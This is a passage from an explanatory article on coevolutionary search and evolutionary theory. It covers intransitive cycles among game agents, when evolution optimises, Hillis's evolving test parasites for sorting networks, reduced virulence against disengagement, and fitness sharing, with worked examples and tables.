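To test this, they built about 1,000 agents for each of a range of games, using standard search programs with various depths and random seeds, and added some agents that tried to lose. They then sorted the agents into layers. The first layer holds the agents that appear in an equilibrium mixture of the whole set, the second holds those in an equilibrium mixture of the remainder, and so on. In all nine real games they examined, the middle layers were the largest. In Blotto, a theorists' game of dividing troops between battlefields,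 the layers kept growing towards the top.

They also simulated selection on these agents. Starting from the weakest, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Above a critical size, which differed between games, populations reached the strongest agents in almost every game. No population size stopped the cycling in the disc game, and a population of one was enough to reach the strongest agent in a purely transitive game. Cycles at middling skill can therefore trap a small population but not a large one, which is one argument for training against a pool of opponents.

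The evidence is better for small board games than for complex video games. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020), a separate comparison, grouped Hex, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four together, but not with the agents from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system. The number of cyclic relations correlated strongly with strength among the AlphaStar agents, unlike in Hex. The AlphaStar agents came from a training run, whereas Czarnecki and colleagues had tried to sample the board-game agents evenly.

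### When evolution optimises

Biologists arrived at a similar test by asking when natural selection maximises anything. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, write ρ(X, E) for the long-run growth rate of a rare type X in environment E, where E includes the other members of the population. A resident type creates its own environment, and its long-run growth rate there is zero. A newcomer invades if its growth rate in that environment is positive.

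Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, define an optimisation principle as a function ψ whose maximum predicts the outcome of evolution whatever set of types is available. They point out that if the function did not have to work for every set of types, one could work out the winner first and then choose any function that peaks there. A designer could always name such a function afterwards, but it would predict nothing.

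An optimisation principle exists if and only if there are functions ψ and φ, here a function of the environment, such that

sign of ρ(X, E) = sign of [ψ(X) + φ(E)]

for every environment that a resident can create. Everything about the environment that decides whether a type grows must fit into one number, φ(E).

The condition is sufficient because a resident X has zero growth in the environment it creates, so φ = −ψ(X) there. A newcomer Y then invades exactly when ψ(Y) is greater than ψ(X). Each successful invader raises ψ and lowers φ, leaving a more capable population in a harsher environment. The condition is also necessary. If only two types are available, ψ can predict the winner only if the type with the higher ψ is the one that can invade the other. This has to hold for every possible pair, and setting φ = −ψ(X) in the environment of each resident X then gives the formula.

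Metz and colleagues illustrate the condition with birds that compete for nest sites. Suppose there are 100 sites, each nesting bird raises 3 young, birds without a site drop out, and half of all nesting birds and young survive the winter. The population settles at 200 birds each spring, so half of them find a site. If a mutant raises 4 young, its numbers grow by 25% a year at first. Once it has taken over, 250 birds compete for the sites, only 40% succeed, and the population stops growing. Selection has maximised the number of young per nest, a quantity a designer could have named in advance, although every bird's success depended on its competitors.

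If a parasite also responds to the make-up of the population, one type might do better when sites are scarce and another when parasites are common, and each could create the conditions that favour the other. No single number then describes the environment. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) therefore conclude in *When does evolution optimize?*, the later journal version, that pure optimisation works only when the feedback between a population and its environment takes a particularly simple form.

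A single rock-paper-scissors triple rules out an optimisation principle, as Gyllenberg and colleagues show, because ψ would have to rise at each of three steps and end where it began. Two types that can each invade the other also rule it out. Hawk-Dove has no cycle, but it fails because hawks spread among doves and doves among hawks. This cannot happen between pure strategies in a symmetric zero-sum game, because both cannot win their match. In those games only cycles, including those that contain a tie, rule out an optimisation principle, so the biological condition becomes a test of who beats whom.

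Having many traits makes simple feedback less likely, at least in models. In *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013) simulated competition within one species, with random interaction strengths between traits. Chaotic evolution became noticeable at about 15 traits, dominated from about 35, and was almost the only behaviour above 75. Without interactions between traits, evolution always settled. Trait interactions in real organisms are not random, so these thresholds may not apply to them.

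### Strong selection with level fitness

The nesting birds improved while their growth rate ended where it started. Fisher had an explanation for such cases. His theorem of 1930 states that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance, which seems to imply that mean fitness always rises. In 1972 George Price showed that Fisher meant only one part of the change. Gandon and Day (2009), in *Evolutionary Epidemiology and the Dynamics of Adaptation*, write the full change as a sum of two differences:

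- The selection part is the mean fitness of the new population in the old environment, minus that of the old population in the old environment.
- The environmental part is the mean fitness of the new population in the new environment, minus its mean fitness in the old one.

For example, suppose a population of the Go programs contains 20% Value, 40% Policy and 40% Zen, each program reproduces in proportion to its win rate, and a match between copies counts as half a win.

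| Program | Share before | Win rate before | Share after | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 20% | 54% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Policy | 40% | 66% | 52.8% | 58.5% |
| Zen | 40% | 32% | 25.6% | 25.8% |

Selection is strong enough that Zen loses more than a third of its share in one generation. The new population would win 54.7% of its games against the old one, so the selection part is +4.7 points. But the new population plays itself and wins 50%, so the environmental part is −4.7 points. The two parts cancel in every generation of any such game.

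The part of the change in mean fitness due to selection is never negative. It equals the variance in fitness in continuous time, and the variance divided by the mean with separate generations. It is positive in both rock-paper-scissors and the number game, so a positive value does not indicate progress on any lasting scale.

Gandon and Day apply the split to hosts and parasites, and add a third term for mutation. The parasite's environment consists of its hosts, and it deteriorates when they evolve resistance or become scarce. In one simulation, selection steadily favoured parasites that spread faster, until the host population collapsed and the parasites died out too. The selection term stayed positive, but the environmental term outweighed it.

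They then compared two forms of coevolution. In the first, a parasite infects only hosts of the matching type, and both sides cycle. In the second, a parasite infects every host with a lower trait value than its own, and both sides escalate. Mean parasite fitness fluctuated around a steady level in both, so it did not distinguish them. Testing parasites against hosts from other times did, but only over long gaps, where parasite fitness rose and fell under cycling and changed steadily in one direction under escalation. Over short gaps, the results were similar in both models. In one simulation, for example, mean fitness averaged about 1.7 against hosts from five generations earlier and 1.45 against hosts from five generations later.

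### Strategies nobody has seen

All of these tests require a list of possible types, which the designer of a coevolutionary system rarely has. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, and Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply stronger. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) warn that it is always possible that a seemingly dominated agent belongs to a cycle whose other members have yet to appear. Mutation may produce those members later in the run.

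One genuine cycle among the programs a run has produced therefore proves that no single scale of strength covers them all. Finding no cycle among a thousand programs doesn't prove that such a scale will continue to hold, because the next mutant could complete a cycle. Identifying a genuine cycle also requires enough matches to make chance an unlikely explanation. If Zen's 60% against Value had come from ten games, Zen would have won at least six about 38% of the time even if the two programs were equally strong.

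## What happened when test cases evolved against the programs they tested?

When most hosts share one defence, parasites that can overcome it multiply, while parasites specialised on a rare defence seldom find a host. Hosts with the common defence then suffer most, and hosts with a rare defence leave more offspring until they become common themselves. In the 1970s and 1980s, the biologist W. D. Hamilton used mathematical arguments and computer simulations to show that this process can keep a host population genetically diverse. He also proposed it as an explanation for sex, which shuffles genes into combinations that parasites have not yet met.

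Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011), in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, measured how parasites affect host diversity in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional mutations. Hosts had to perform at least one of nine logic tasks to get the resource they needed for copying, and a parasite could infect a host only if it performed one of the same tasks. Hosts could therefore escape by switching to a new task, and parasites could follow by evolving to perform it too. The researchers compared 50 populations with parasites to 50 without, excluding cases in which the parasites died out. Parasites raised the hosts' score on a standard diversity index by 1.78, which corresponds to about six times as many equally common types.

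In another set of runs, Zaman and colleagues switched mutation off halfway through, so no new host types could arise. Populations with parasites still remained more diverse than those without, by the equivalent of about three times as many types. Novelty alone cannot explain this difference, so Brisson's warning about confusing rare types with new ones does not apply here.

### Hillis's sorting networks

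Danny Hillis used the same mechanism to improve a search method. *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes an attempt to evolve sorting networks on the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 processors.

A sorting network is a fixed list of steps. Each step compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For three numbers, comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again sorts any input. Without the last step, the network still sorts four of the six possible orders but fails on 2, 3, 1 and on 3, 2, 1. Particular inputs can therefore reveal that a network is imperfect.

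The challenge is to sort any 16 numbers with as few exchanges as possible. In 1962, Bose and Nelson found a network with 65 and conjectured that no smaller one existed. Others reduced the number to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and Green found a network with 60 later that year. Green's was still the smallest known when Hillis wrote and remained so thirty years later, although nobody had proved that a smaller one is impossible.

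Hillis gave each evolving network two copies of its genome, as in animals that inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent. Each copy had 60 places, and each place named two positions to compare. Where the copies agreed, the network made that comparison once, and where they differed, it made both. A network could have between 60 and 120 comparisons, and evolution could pass through long networks on the way to short ones. Hillis chose 60 so that a network with two identical copies would match Green's record. He also started every network with 32 comparisons that most of the best known networks share, so evolution only had to find the rest.

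The population consisted of 65,536 networks on a square grid with opposite edges joined. A network's score was the percentage of test inputs it sorted correctly. The better half of the population became parents, mated with others nearby on the grid, and left their offspring in the same place. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 exchanges, no better than the 1962 result.

Hillis saw two reasons why progress stopped. A few equally good solutions spread early and each took over a region of the grid, and crosses between them did not work. The tests had also become too easy. A network that fails on one input in a thousand passes 15 random tests about 98.5% of the time, so it usually scores the same as a perfect network. A complete check takes 65,536 tests, one for each sequence of 16 zeros and ones, because a network that sorts all of these will sort any 16 numbers.

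Hillis then added a second population, the parasites, to the same grid. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test cases for the network at its site. The network's score depended on how many of these cases it sorted, and the parasite's score was the number that the network failed to sort. Parasites reproduced, mutated and recombined in the same way as networks. Runs with parasites gave consistently better and faster results, and the best network had 61 exchanges, four fewer than the best without parasites but one more than Green's.

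### Why a common weakness became costly

Hillis describes the evolving tests as a "frequency selective fitness function" for the networks. Suppose that the population contains two imperfect types, P and Q, which fail on different inputs, and that 80% of the networks are P. If parasites met networks at random, selection would work as follows:

- A parasite with ten tests that P fails causes 8 failures on average, while one with ten tests that Q fails causes only 2.
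- Parasites aimed at P therefore reproduce more, until they make up, say, 80% of the parasites.
- P now fails 80% of its tests and Q fails 20%, so Q spreads.
- Once Q is common, tests aimed at Q cause more failures, and the parasites shift towards them.

As with predators and prey, P's success lowers its own score only through its effect on the other population. On Hillis's grid, each parasite meets only one network, so this happens patch by patch.

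A network that sorts every input passes all its tests however common it becomes, so it can stay the most common type, unlike any type in rock-paper-scissors. Parasites can therefore break up a population of mediocre networks without preventing a correct one from taking over. Hillis reports that runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites kept changing even after tens of thousands.

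### Was it the parasites?

Both versions of Hillis's experiment used the grid, so the grid alone cannot explain the difference. But adding parasites changed several things at once. The tests varied over time and from place to place, they targeted weaknesses, and there were few enough of them that each generation took less computation, which allowed longer runs. Hillis also tried changing the tests without evolving them, but he described only the evolving version because it gave the most interesting results. He did not report how many runs he made or how much their results varied. The drop from 65 to 61 therefore does not show which of these changes mattered.

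Pagie and Mitchell (2002), in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, separated some of them in a different task. They evolved cellular automata, here rings of 149 cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a shared rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its three neighbours on either side. The rule has to turn the whole ring to 1s if it started with a majority of 1s, and to 0s otherwise. This is hard because each cell's new value depends on only seven of the 149 cells.

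Evolution usually finds three kinds of rule in turn. Default rules always give the same answer and are right about half the time. Block-expanding rules give one answer unless the ring contains a long block of the opposite digit, which they then spread around the ring. They are right in 55% to 72% of hard cases. Particle rules use interactions between larger patterns that form in the ring and score 72% or more.

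Pagie and Mitchell placed 900 rules on a 30 by 30 grid and tested each one on the nine starting strings at its own site and the eight neighbouring sites. In one version the strings evolved, and in the other the program drew new random strings every generation. They ran each version 100 times for 5,000 generations. Particle rules appeared in 86 of the 100 runs with evolving strings and in 2 of the 100 with random ones. The grid, the changing tests and the small number of tests were the same in both versions, so none of these alone explains the gap.

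While block-expanding rules were common, many of the evolving strings consisted mostly of 0s but included a long block of 1s, or the reverse, which led those rules to the wrong answer. To see how much these misleading blocks mattered, Pagie and Mitchell ran a third version in which only the proportion of 1s could evolve. The program made a fresh random string with that proportion, so the strings could become harder but could not inherit a misleading block. Particle rules appeared in 23 runs in this version. Adjusting the difficulty therefore helped, but most of the advantage depended on specific patterns that misled the current rules.

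Strings aimed at the current rules made particle rules much more likely to appear, but those rules were slightly less accurate on ordinary hard strings. The best particle rules averaged 76% accuracy in the full version and 80% in the version without inherited patterns.

The grid also matters, though not by itself. In earlier work that Pagie and Mitchell describe, Pagie and Paulien Hogeweg continually shuffled the positions of rules and strings in a similar model. The two populations then adapted to each other in a cycle, with rules that always answer 0 alternating with rules that always answer 1. Without shuffling, different types could survive in different places, and good general rules evolved.

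Williams's 2004 thesis, *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, which Mitchell supervised, compared five ways of testing formulas. A correct formula had to match a curved surface to within 0.01 at each of 676 points. Each run had 2,500 formulas on a grid. In the two coevolutionary methods, every site also had a parasite, which was one of the 676 points and was scored by how far the formula at its site missed the target there. A run succeeded if a correct formula appeared within 500 generations and survived for 50 generations.

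| Method | How each formula earned its score | Successful runs out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolution | Error on nine evolving points at its own and neighbouring sites | 39 (78%) |
| Coevolution with global evaluation | Error on all 2,500 evolving points | 26 (52%) |
| Random tests | Error on nine random points | 7 (14%) |
| Resource sharing | Credit for each of the 676 points it matched, divided among all formulas that matched it | 6 (12%) |
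| Complete testing | Error on all 676 points | 0 |

Complete testing scored each formula most accurately but never succeeded. It made small improvements to existing formulas but no large jumps. Resource sharing, a form of fitness sharing, kept the population diverse but succeeded in only six runs, so diversity alone does not explain why coevolution did well.

The gap between 78% and 52% is harder to interpret because global evaluation both removed local testing and raised the number of tests per formula from nine to 2,500. The comparison shows that local testing on a few points worked better than testing on all the parasites. It doesn't show what would happen without a grid, because parasites were still scored against the formula at their own site and parents still came from the neighbourhood.

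Pagie and Hogeweg's original 1997 version of this experiment gave a less decisive result. Coevolution succeeded in 9 of 20 runs, random tests in 7 and complete testing in none, which suggested that using only a few tests mattered more than evolving them. Williams traced coevolution's lower success in 1997 to the starting parasites, which all began at the same point. When Williams started them that way too, the success rate fell to about the 1997 level. Williams could not explain why random tests did worse in the newer runs than in 1997, although with so few runs chance may account for part of the difference.

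Together, the experiments support Hillis's idea that tests help by following the population's current weaknesses. Pagie and Mitchell provide the better evidence because they changed only the source of the tests and got a very large difference. Neither experiment used sorting networks, so they explain Hillis's own result only by analogy.

### When one side wins every contest

In the number game, selection cannot favor 0.6 over 0.4 if every opponent is at 0.9. Likewise, if the parasites beat all the hosts, scores don't differ within either population, so both drift at random. Researchers call this disengagement.

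Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, explains why a population close to disengagement tends to disengage. When most parasites win all their contests, the few that still lose to some hosts are the only ones whose results distinguish better hosts from worse ones. These parasites also have the lowest scores, so they leave the fewest offspring, and selection removes the tests that the hosts need.

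The danger is greatest when one side's task is easier than the other's. Early in a run like Hillis's, it is much easier to find a list that a network fails to sort than to find a network that sorts it.

In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) produced disengagement in a version of the number game in which each individual is a string of 100 bits and its value is the number of 1s. The two populations, hosts and parasites, had 25 individuals each and started with only 0s. Every individual played five random opponents, and the one with more 1s won. Cartlidge and Bullock gave the parasites an advantage by setting the probability that a mutated bit became a 1 to 75% for parasites and 50% for hosts. Without selection, parasites therefore drift towards 75 ones and hosts towards 50.

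In a typical run, both populations came close to 100 ones and then separated. They were disengaged from about generation 150 to 175 and again from 250 to 500. During these periods both lost much of what they had gained, even though the parasites won every contest. The populations re-engaged only when chance mutations closed the gap between them.

### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Bullock took their remedy from biology, where a parasite that harms its host too much can harm its own prospects. Cartlidge's example is the myxoma virus, which the Australian authorities released in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years the rabbits had become more resistant and the virus less deadly. The virus settled at an intermediate level of virulence, because a strain has little time to spread if it kills rabbits quickly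 or is so mild that they recover quickly.

Parasites in an evolutionary algorithm normally gain from every victory. Under reduced virulence, the programmer changes that. The algorithm divides each parasite's number of wins by that of the best parasite in its generation, which gives a score x between 0 and 1. The parasite's fitness is then

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where λ is the virulence, a number from 0.5 to 1. Fitness peaks at 1 when x = λ and falls off equally on both sides. Suppose the best parasite wins all five of its contests and another wins four, with λ = 0.75. The unbeaten parasite has x = 1 and a fitness of 2.667 − 1.778 = 0.889. The other has x = 0.8 and a fitness of 2.133 − 1.138 = 0.996, so it is more likely to reproduce.

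| Score relative to the best parasite (x) | Fitness at λ = 1 | Fitness at λ = 0.75 | Fitness at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

With λ = 1, more wins always mean higher fitness, as in an ordinary coevolutionary algorithm. With λ = 0.5, the best parasite gets zero fitness, even if it won only two contests out of five, because x measures a parasite's wins relative to those of other parasites, not to the number of contests. The rule can therefore hold parasites back even when they are not ahead.

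Cartlidge and Bullock repeated their typical run with the same random numbers but lowered the virulence, λ, from 1 to 0.75 at generation 250, and the second period of disengagement did not occur. When they used 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout and both kept a high number of 1s. Averages over 50 runs in Cartlidge's thesis also show that lower virulence generally meant fewer disengaged generations, and that it helped most when the parasites' advantage was large.

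Reduced virulence cannot reverse disengagement. If every parasite wins every contest, all have x = 1 and the same fitness, whatever λ is. Cartlidge confirmed this by starting populations far apart and finding that λ did not affect how long they took to meet. After they met, however, lower virulence made them more likely to stay engaged.

Lowering virulence (λ) makes opponents weaker. Cartlidge measured this effect with a single population that played itself and so could hardly disengage. The average number of 1s was 99.1 with λ = 1, 94.8 with λ = 0.75 and 75.1 with λ = 0.5. The best setting is therefore the highest virulence at which the populations stay engaged. Disengagement can do more harm than lower virulence, though. Hosts that faced random strings instead of evolving parasites hovered around 60 1s, while disengaged hosts drifted around 50, so coevolution can do worse than random testing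 even in a game that suits it.

In a second game, Cartlidge and Bullock rewarded hosts for matching a parasite's pattern of heads and tails. Each parasite was a string of 100 heads and tails, and the more heads it had, the more likely it was to make the contest about heads. To win a contest about heads, the host needed heads in at least 30 of the places where the parasite had them. Contests about tails worked the same way. With λ = 1, the hosts swung between mostly heads and mostly tails, and the parasites sometimes won every contest. With λ = 0.5, the hosts settled on a mixture that could beat some parasites in either kind of contest. The parasites did not become easy to match, because hosts soon beat any that strayed far from an even split of heads and tails.

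Pagie and Mitchell had also restrained their parasites, using a formula made for their task. A starting string scored nothing if the rule classified it correctly. If the rule got it wrong, the string scored the distance between its proportion of 1s and one half. A misclassified string with 40% 1s scored 0.1, while one with 49%, which is much harder to classify, scored only 0.01. In their 86 successful runs, strings therefore scored most when a rule misclassified a case that should have been easy. Reduced virulence is more general, because it needs only a count of wins.

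In both cases, the programmers changed what a parasite had to do to reproduce, but they did not choose the parasites. With λ set to 0.75, mutation still supplies the strings, and the hosts alive at the time determine which strings win three-quarters as often as the best one.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2002), in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, also tried reduced virulence on sorting networks, and the results suggested that it can help in practical problems. However, a good value of λ is hard to choose in advance because the risk of disengagement differs between systems and changes during a run. Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud (2011), in *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization*, therefore used a machine learning method to adjust the virulence during the run. In tests on sorting networks and mazes, they found this more efficient than ordinary reduced virulence.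 The designer writes the rule for adjusting the virulence, but the virulence at any moment depends on how closely matched the two populations are.

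## How does fitness sharing make rarity pay?

In Hillis's system, a common type of network lost its advantage only after parasites had evolved tests that it failed. Fitness sharing has a similar effect immediately, because it changes the score itself. The algorithm divides a reward among the individuals that earn it in the same way, so each gets less as their number grows. John Holland introduced the idea in 1975, and David Goldberg and Jon Richardson gave it its standard form in 1987. Their aim, which was unrelated to opponents, was to find several solutions in a single run, because an ordinary evolutionary algorithm usually ends with nearly the whole population at one.

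### Dividing a score by the number of neighbours

Goldberg and Richardson's method is called explicit sharing, because the programmer has to state how to measure similarity. The algorithm computes

shared fitness of i = fᵢ ÷ Σⱼ sh(dᵢⱼ)

where fᵢ is the ordinary score of individual i and dᵢⱼ is the distance between i and j, for example the number of bits in which two strings differ. The sum runs over the whole population, including i itself. The sharing function sh turns each distance into a degree of similarity between 0 and 1. Its most common form, according to Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, is

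sh(d) = 1 − (d/σ)^α if d is less than σ, and 0 otherwise

Here σ is the niche radius, the distance at which two individuals stop counting as similar, and α is usually 1. With σ = 0.1 and α = 1, an identical copy adds 1 to the sum, an individual at a distance of 0.04 adds 0.6, and one at 0.1 or more adds nothing. The sum, called the niche count, is roughly the number of individuals near i.

Suppose a fixed problem has two peaks, worth 8 and 4, further apart than the niche radius, and each of 60 individuals sits on one or the other. With 30 on each, the shared scores are 8/30 = 0.27 and 4/30 = 0.13, so the higher peak gains individuals. With 50 on the higher peak and 10 on the lower, the scores are 0.16 and 0.4, so the lower peak gains. At 40 and 20 everyone scores 0.2, so the population stays there, apart from chance fluctuations. Without sharing, proportional selection would also move the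 population from 30 and 30 to 40 and 20, but it would then continue to 48 and 12, 53 and 7, and eventually 60 and 0.

This balance depends on the radius. If σ is larger than the distance between the peaks, individuals on one peak count partly as neighbours of those on the other. When sh between the peaks is 0.25, the balance shifts to about 47 individuals on the higher peak and 13 on the lower. When sh is 0.5 or more, the lower peak empties. With α = 1, this happens when the radius is at least twice the distance between the peaks. Ecologists have an equivalent condition for whether two competing species can coexist.

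Sareni and Krähenbühl call the choice of radius the method's major flaw. To set the radius well, a designer needs to know how far apart the good solutions are before finding them, and a single radius suits only solutions that are about equally spaced.

The selection method matters too. One of their test problems had five peaks, with heights from 1 down to 0.25. Ideally, 100 individuals would settle on these peaks in groups of about 29, 27, 22, 14 and 7. They switched mutation off, so a type that disappeared could not return. Proportional selection, with the same low-noise sampling that steadied finite Hawk-Dove populations, came closest to these sizes. Tournament selection produced large fluctuations and no stable groups.

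### Dividing the reward for each test

Implicit sharing gives every test a fixed reward and splits it among the individuals that pass, so it needs no measure of distance. The method came out of work on the immune system. Forrest, Perelson and Smith (1992) analysed a model in which evolving "antibodies" had to match a set of "antigens". No single antibody could match them all, so the population had to cover the set jointly. To split the rewards, the program repeatedly picked an antigen and a small sample of antibodies, and only the best match in the sample scored. An antibody with many copies often had to compete with them for the same points.

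The two-peak example also applies to tests. If type P passes eight tests and type Q passes four others, 60 individuals again settle at 40 P and 20 Q. But suppose Q's four tests are among P's eight. Each Q then earns 4/60, while each P earns 4/60 plus a share of the four tests that only P passes. Q always scores less and dies out, however rare it becomes, because implicit sharing rewards unusual abilities and Q has none. Explicit sharing could preserve Q if the designer's distance measure compared code and Q's code differed enough from P's.

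Horn (1997), in *The Nature of Niching*, traces both to the same observation that, in nature, dividing a finite resource among competitors limits how many can live on it.

### Opponents that few others can beat

In the 1990s, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew adapted sharing to competitive coevolution by letting opponents take the place of tests. Under competitive fitness sharing,

fitness of i = Σ 1/Nⱼ, summed over every opponent j that i beats

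where Nⱼ is the number of individuals that beat opponent j. In the following example, A and B beat the same three opponents, and only C beats opponent 4.

| Individual | Opponents it beats | Number of wins | Shared score | Shared score after two more copies of A arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At first, only A and B beat opponents 1, 2 and 3, so each of those wins is worth half a point. After two more copies of A are added, four individuals beat these opponents and each win is worth a quarter. C now leads with a single win, which is worth a full point because no one else beats that opponent. B's score falls as much as A's, even if their code has nothing in common.

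In a game with a clear order of strength, competitive sharing strengthens selection for strength, because the strongest players win the rare victories. It does not protect individuals merely for being weak. Suppose X beats opponent 1, Y beats 1 and 2, and Z beats 1, 2 and 3. Counting wins gives them 1, 2 and 3 points, while sharing gives them 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, so Z's score rises from three times X's to five and a half times. Backgammon may have a clear order of strength, since Çakman (2008) found it highly transitive among coevolving neural networks.

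Rosin and Belew also proposed shared sampling, a way to choose a small but varied set of opponents when playing every match would take too long. The algorithm first picks the individual that won most often in the previous generation. It then picks one that did well against opponents the first did not beat, and continues until the sample is large enough. If X beat four opponents, Y beat three of the same four and Z beat two others, the algorithm picks X and then Z, even though Y won more often than Z.

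They tried these methods on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game of removing objects from piles. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, later tested them on small-board Go. They evolved two populations of neural networks against each other and also used a third Rosin and Belew technique, a "hall of fame" of past champions kept as extra opponents. For comparison, they evolved other networks against a fixed program, gnugo, and these took 18 generations to beat it and then stopped improving. In a typical coevolutionary run, the networks beat gnugo after 5 generations and kept getting better, and from about the seventh generation they could beat all the networks that had trained on gnugo.

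Lubberts and Miikkulainen then removed one technique at a time and counted how many generations the networks needed, on average, to beat gnugo:

| Technique removed | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Hall of fame | 12 |
| Shared sampling | 20 |
| Competitive fitness sharing | 29 |

Fitness sharing made the largest difference. But beating gnugo did not require strong play, because the program was apparently not designed for such small boards, and people could still beat the networks fairly easily. Lubberts and Miikkulainen also did not report how many runs they averaged or how much the runs varied.

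### How sharing moves the balance

Ficici and colleagues note that under plain proportional selection, every state that attracts the population is a Nash equilibrium. With sharing, this is no longer guaranteed. In separate work, Ficici, Melnik and Pollack applied similarity-based and competitive sharing to games whose equilibrium is a mixture of types, and found that neither reliably reached it. The methods they tested led to cycles, chaos or resting points with no justification in game theory.

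Hawk-Dove shows how such a resting point arises. With the earlier payoffs, hawks and doves score equally when hawks make up 58.3% of the population. Suppose explicit sharing treats the two types as separate niches, and the algorithm adds 26 to each score, then divides by the number of individuals of that type. The population then settles at 52.5% hawks. Hawks earn 10.6 points per contest at that point and doves only 7.1, but hawks do not spread because the division cancels their advantage. Without sharing, the added constant changes only how fast the population changes, but with sharing it also affects where the population settles. Adding 100 instead of 26 moves the resting point to 51% hawks.

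The two kinds of sharing can even have opposite effects on the same game. In rock-paper-scissors without sharing, the swings widened from generation to generation. Starting again from 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, proportional selection now gives:

| Generation | Explicit sharing: rock, paper, scissors | Competitive sharing: rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
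| 1 | 30%, 43%, 27% | 20%, 50%, 30% |
| 2 | 28%, 34%, 38% | 30%, 20%, 50% |
| 3 | 34%, 30%, 36% | 50%, 30%, 20% |

Explicit sharing brings the population to the even mixture, while competitive sharing makes it repeat the same three states forever. Under competitive sharing, only rocks beat scissors, so all the rocks together earn one point for each scissors, however many rocks there are. Rock's share in the next generation therefore equals the current share of scissors, and the same holds for the other two types. Rare types do well under both methods, but that does not guarantee that the population settles.

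Cartlidge and Bullock also warn that sharing encourages populations to divide into specialists, which can leave them stuck in a "mediocre stable state". Suppose 30 hosts beat all ten parasites of one kind and 30 other hosts beat all ten of another kind. Each host scores 10/30 = 0.33. A mutant that beats all twenty parasites would score 0.65 and spread, but an intermediate mutant that beats four of each kind scores only 0.26 and probably disappears. Sharing keeps both groups of specialists in place because hosts in whichever group becomes scarcer score higher.

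Sharing also does not solve disengagement, because when parasites win every contest, they split the rewards equally and the hosts receive none. Cartlidge and Bullock point out that Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack had to restrain their parasites even though they used resource sharing.

### Separating sharing from coevolution

Juillé and Pollack combined sharing with evolving tests and credited their success to coevolution. In *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata*, Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield examined the effects of the two techniques separately. They used the same cellular automaton task as Pagie and Mitchell, with Juillé and Pollack's settings. They ran each method 50 times for 1,000 generations, with 200 rules in each population. The table gives the percentage of runs that produced a rule with at least the stated accuracy.

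| Resource sharing | Starting strings | 70% accuracy | 75% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Random | 29% | 18% | 6% |
| Yes | Random | 43% | 37% | 10% |
| Yes | Evolving | 47% | 45% | 27% |

Werfel and colleagues did not run coevolution without sharing, because Jan Paredis had already tried a somewhat different version of it. In Paredis's experiment, the rules and strings took turns beating each other, and no run produced a rule with 70% accuracy. Werfel and colleagues therefore concluded that sharing was the key technique and that coevolution helped only when combined with it.

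Their figures only partly support this. Sharing doubled the success rate at 75% accuracy, while evolving strings added little. At 80%, most of the gain came with the evolving strings. With so few runs, the difference between 29% and 43% could also be chance. Pagie and Mitchell's coevolving rules usually succeeded without sharing when placed on a grid, while sharing alone seldom succeeded in Williams's formula task. Coevolution seems to need some way of keeping the population varied, such as sharing.

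Sharing affected variety as intended. Werfel and colleagues measured the average number of bits that differed between two rules' 128-bit tables, in one typical run of each method. With neither sharing nor coevolution, this average declined slowly from about 18 to 12 during a long period without innovations. With sharing alone it stayed near 17.5, and with both it rose from about 15 to 21.

### Who decides that rarity pays?

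In the runs with sharing and random strings, the program drew new strings every generation from a distribution the researchers chose, so no opponent evolved. A rule's score still depended on which strings the other rules could classify, so its fitness was frequency-dependent.

In the simpler two-peak problem, an individual on the higher peak outscores one on the lower peak when each peak holds 30 individuals, but scores less when the higher peak holds 50 and the lower holds 10. This is the same kind of reversal that C and D caused between A and B, so the fitness is fully frequency-dependent. But the designer set the heights of the peaks, chose the distance measure and the radius, and wrote the rule that divides the scores. Anyone who knows these choices can work out before the run that 60 individuals will settle with 40 on the higher peak and 20 on the lower. Frequency dependence alone therefore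 does not make selection endogenous. Opponents can also come from the evolving population without causing such reversals. In a transitive game, no change in the opponents can put the weaker of two agents ahead.

Reproduction determines how many individuals sit on each peak, so one part of every shared score is endogenous. With 50 individuals on the higher peak and 10 on the lower, crowding turns selection against the better solution. But crowding can only divide a reward that the designer has already set. A worthless solution stays worthless however few individuals use it, and the shared scores on the two peaks never total more than 8 and 4 respectively.

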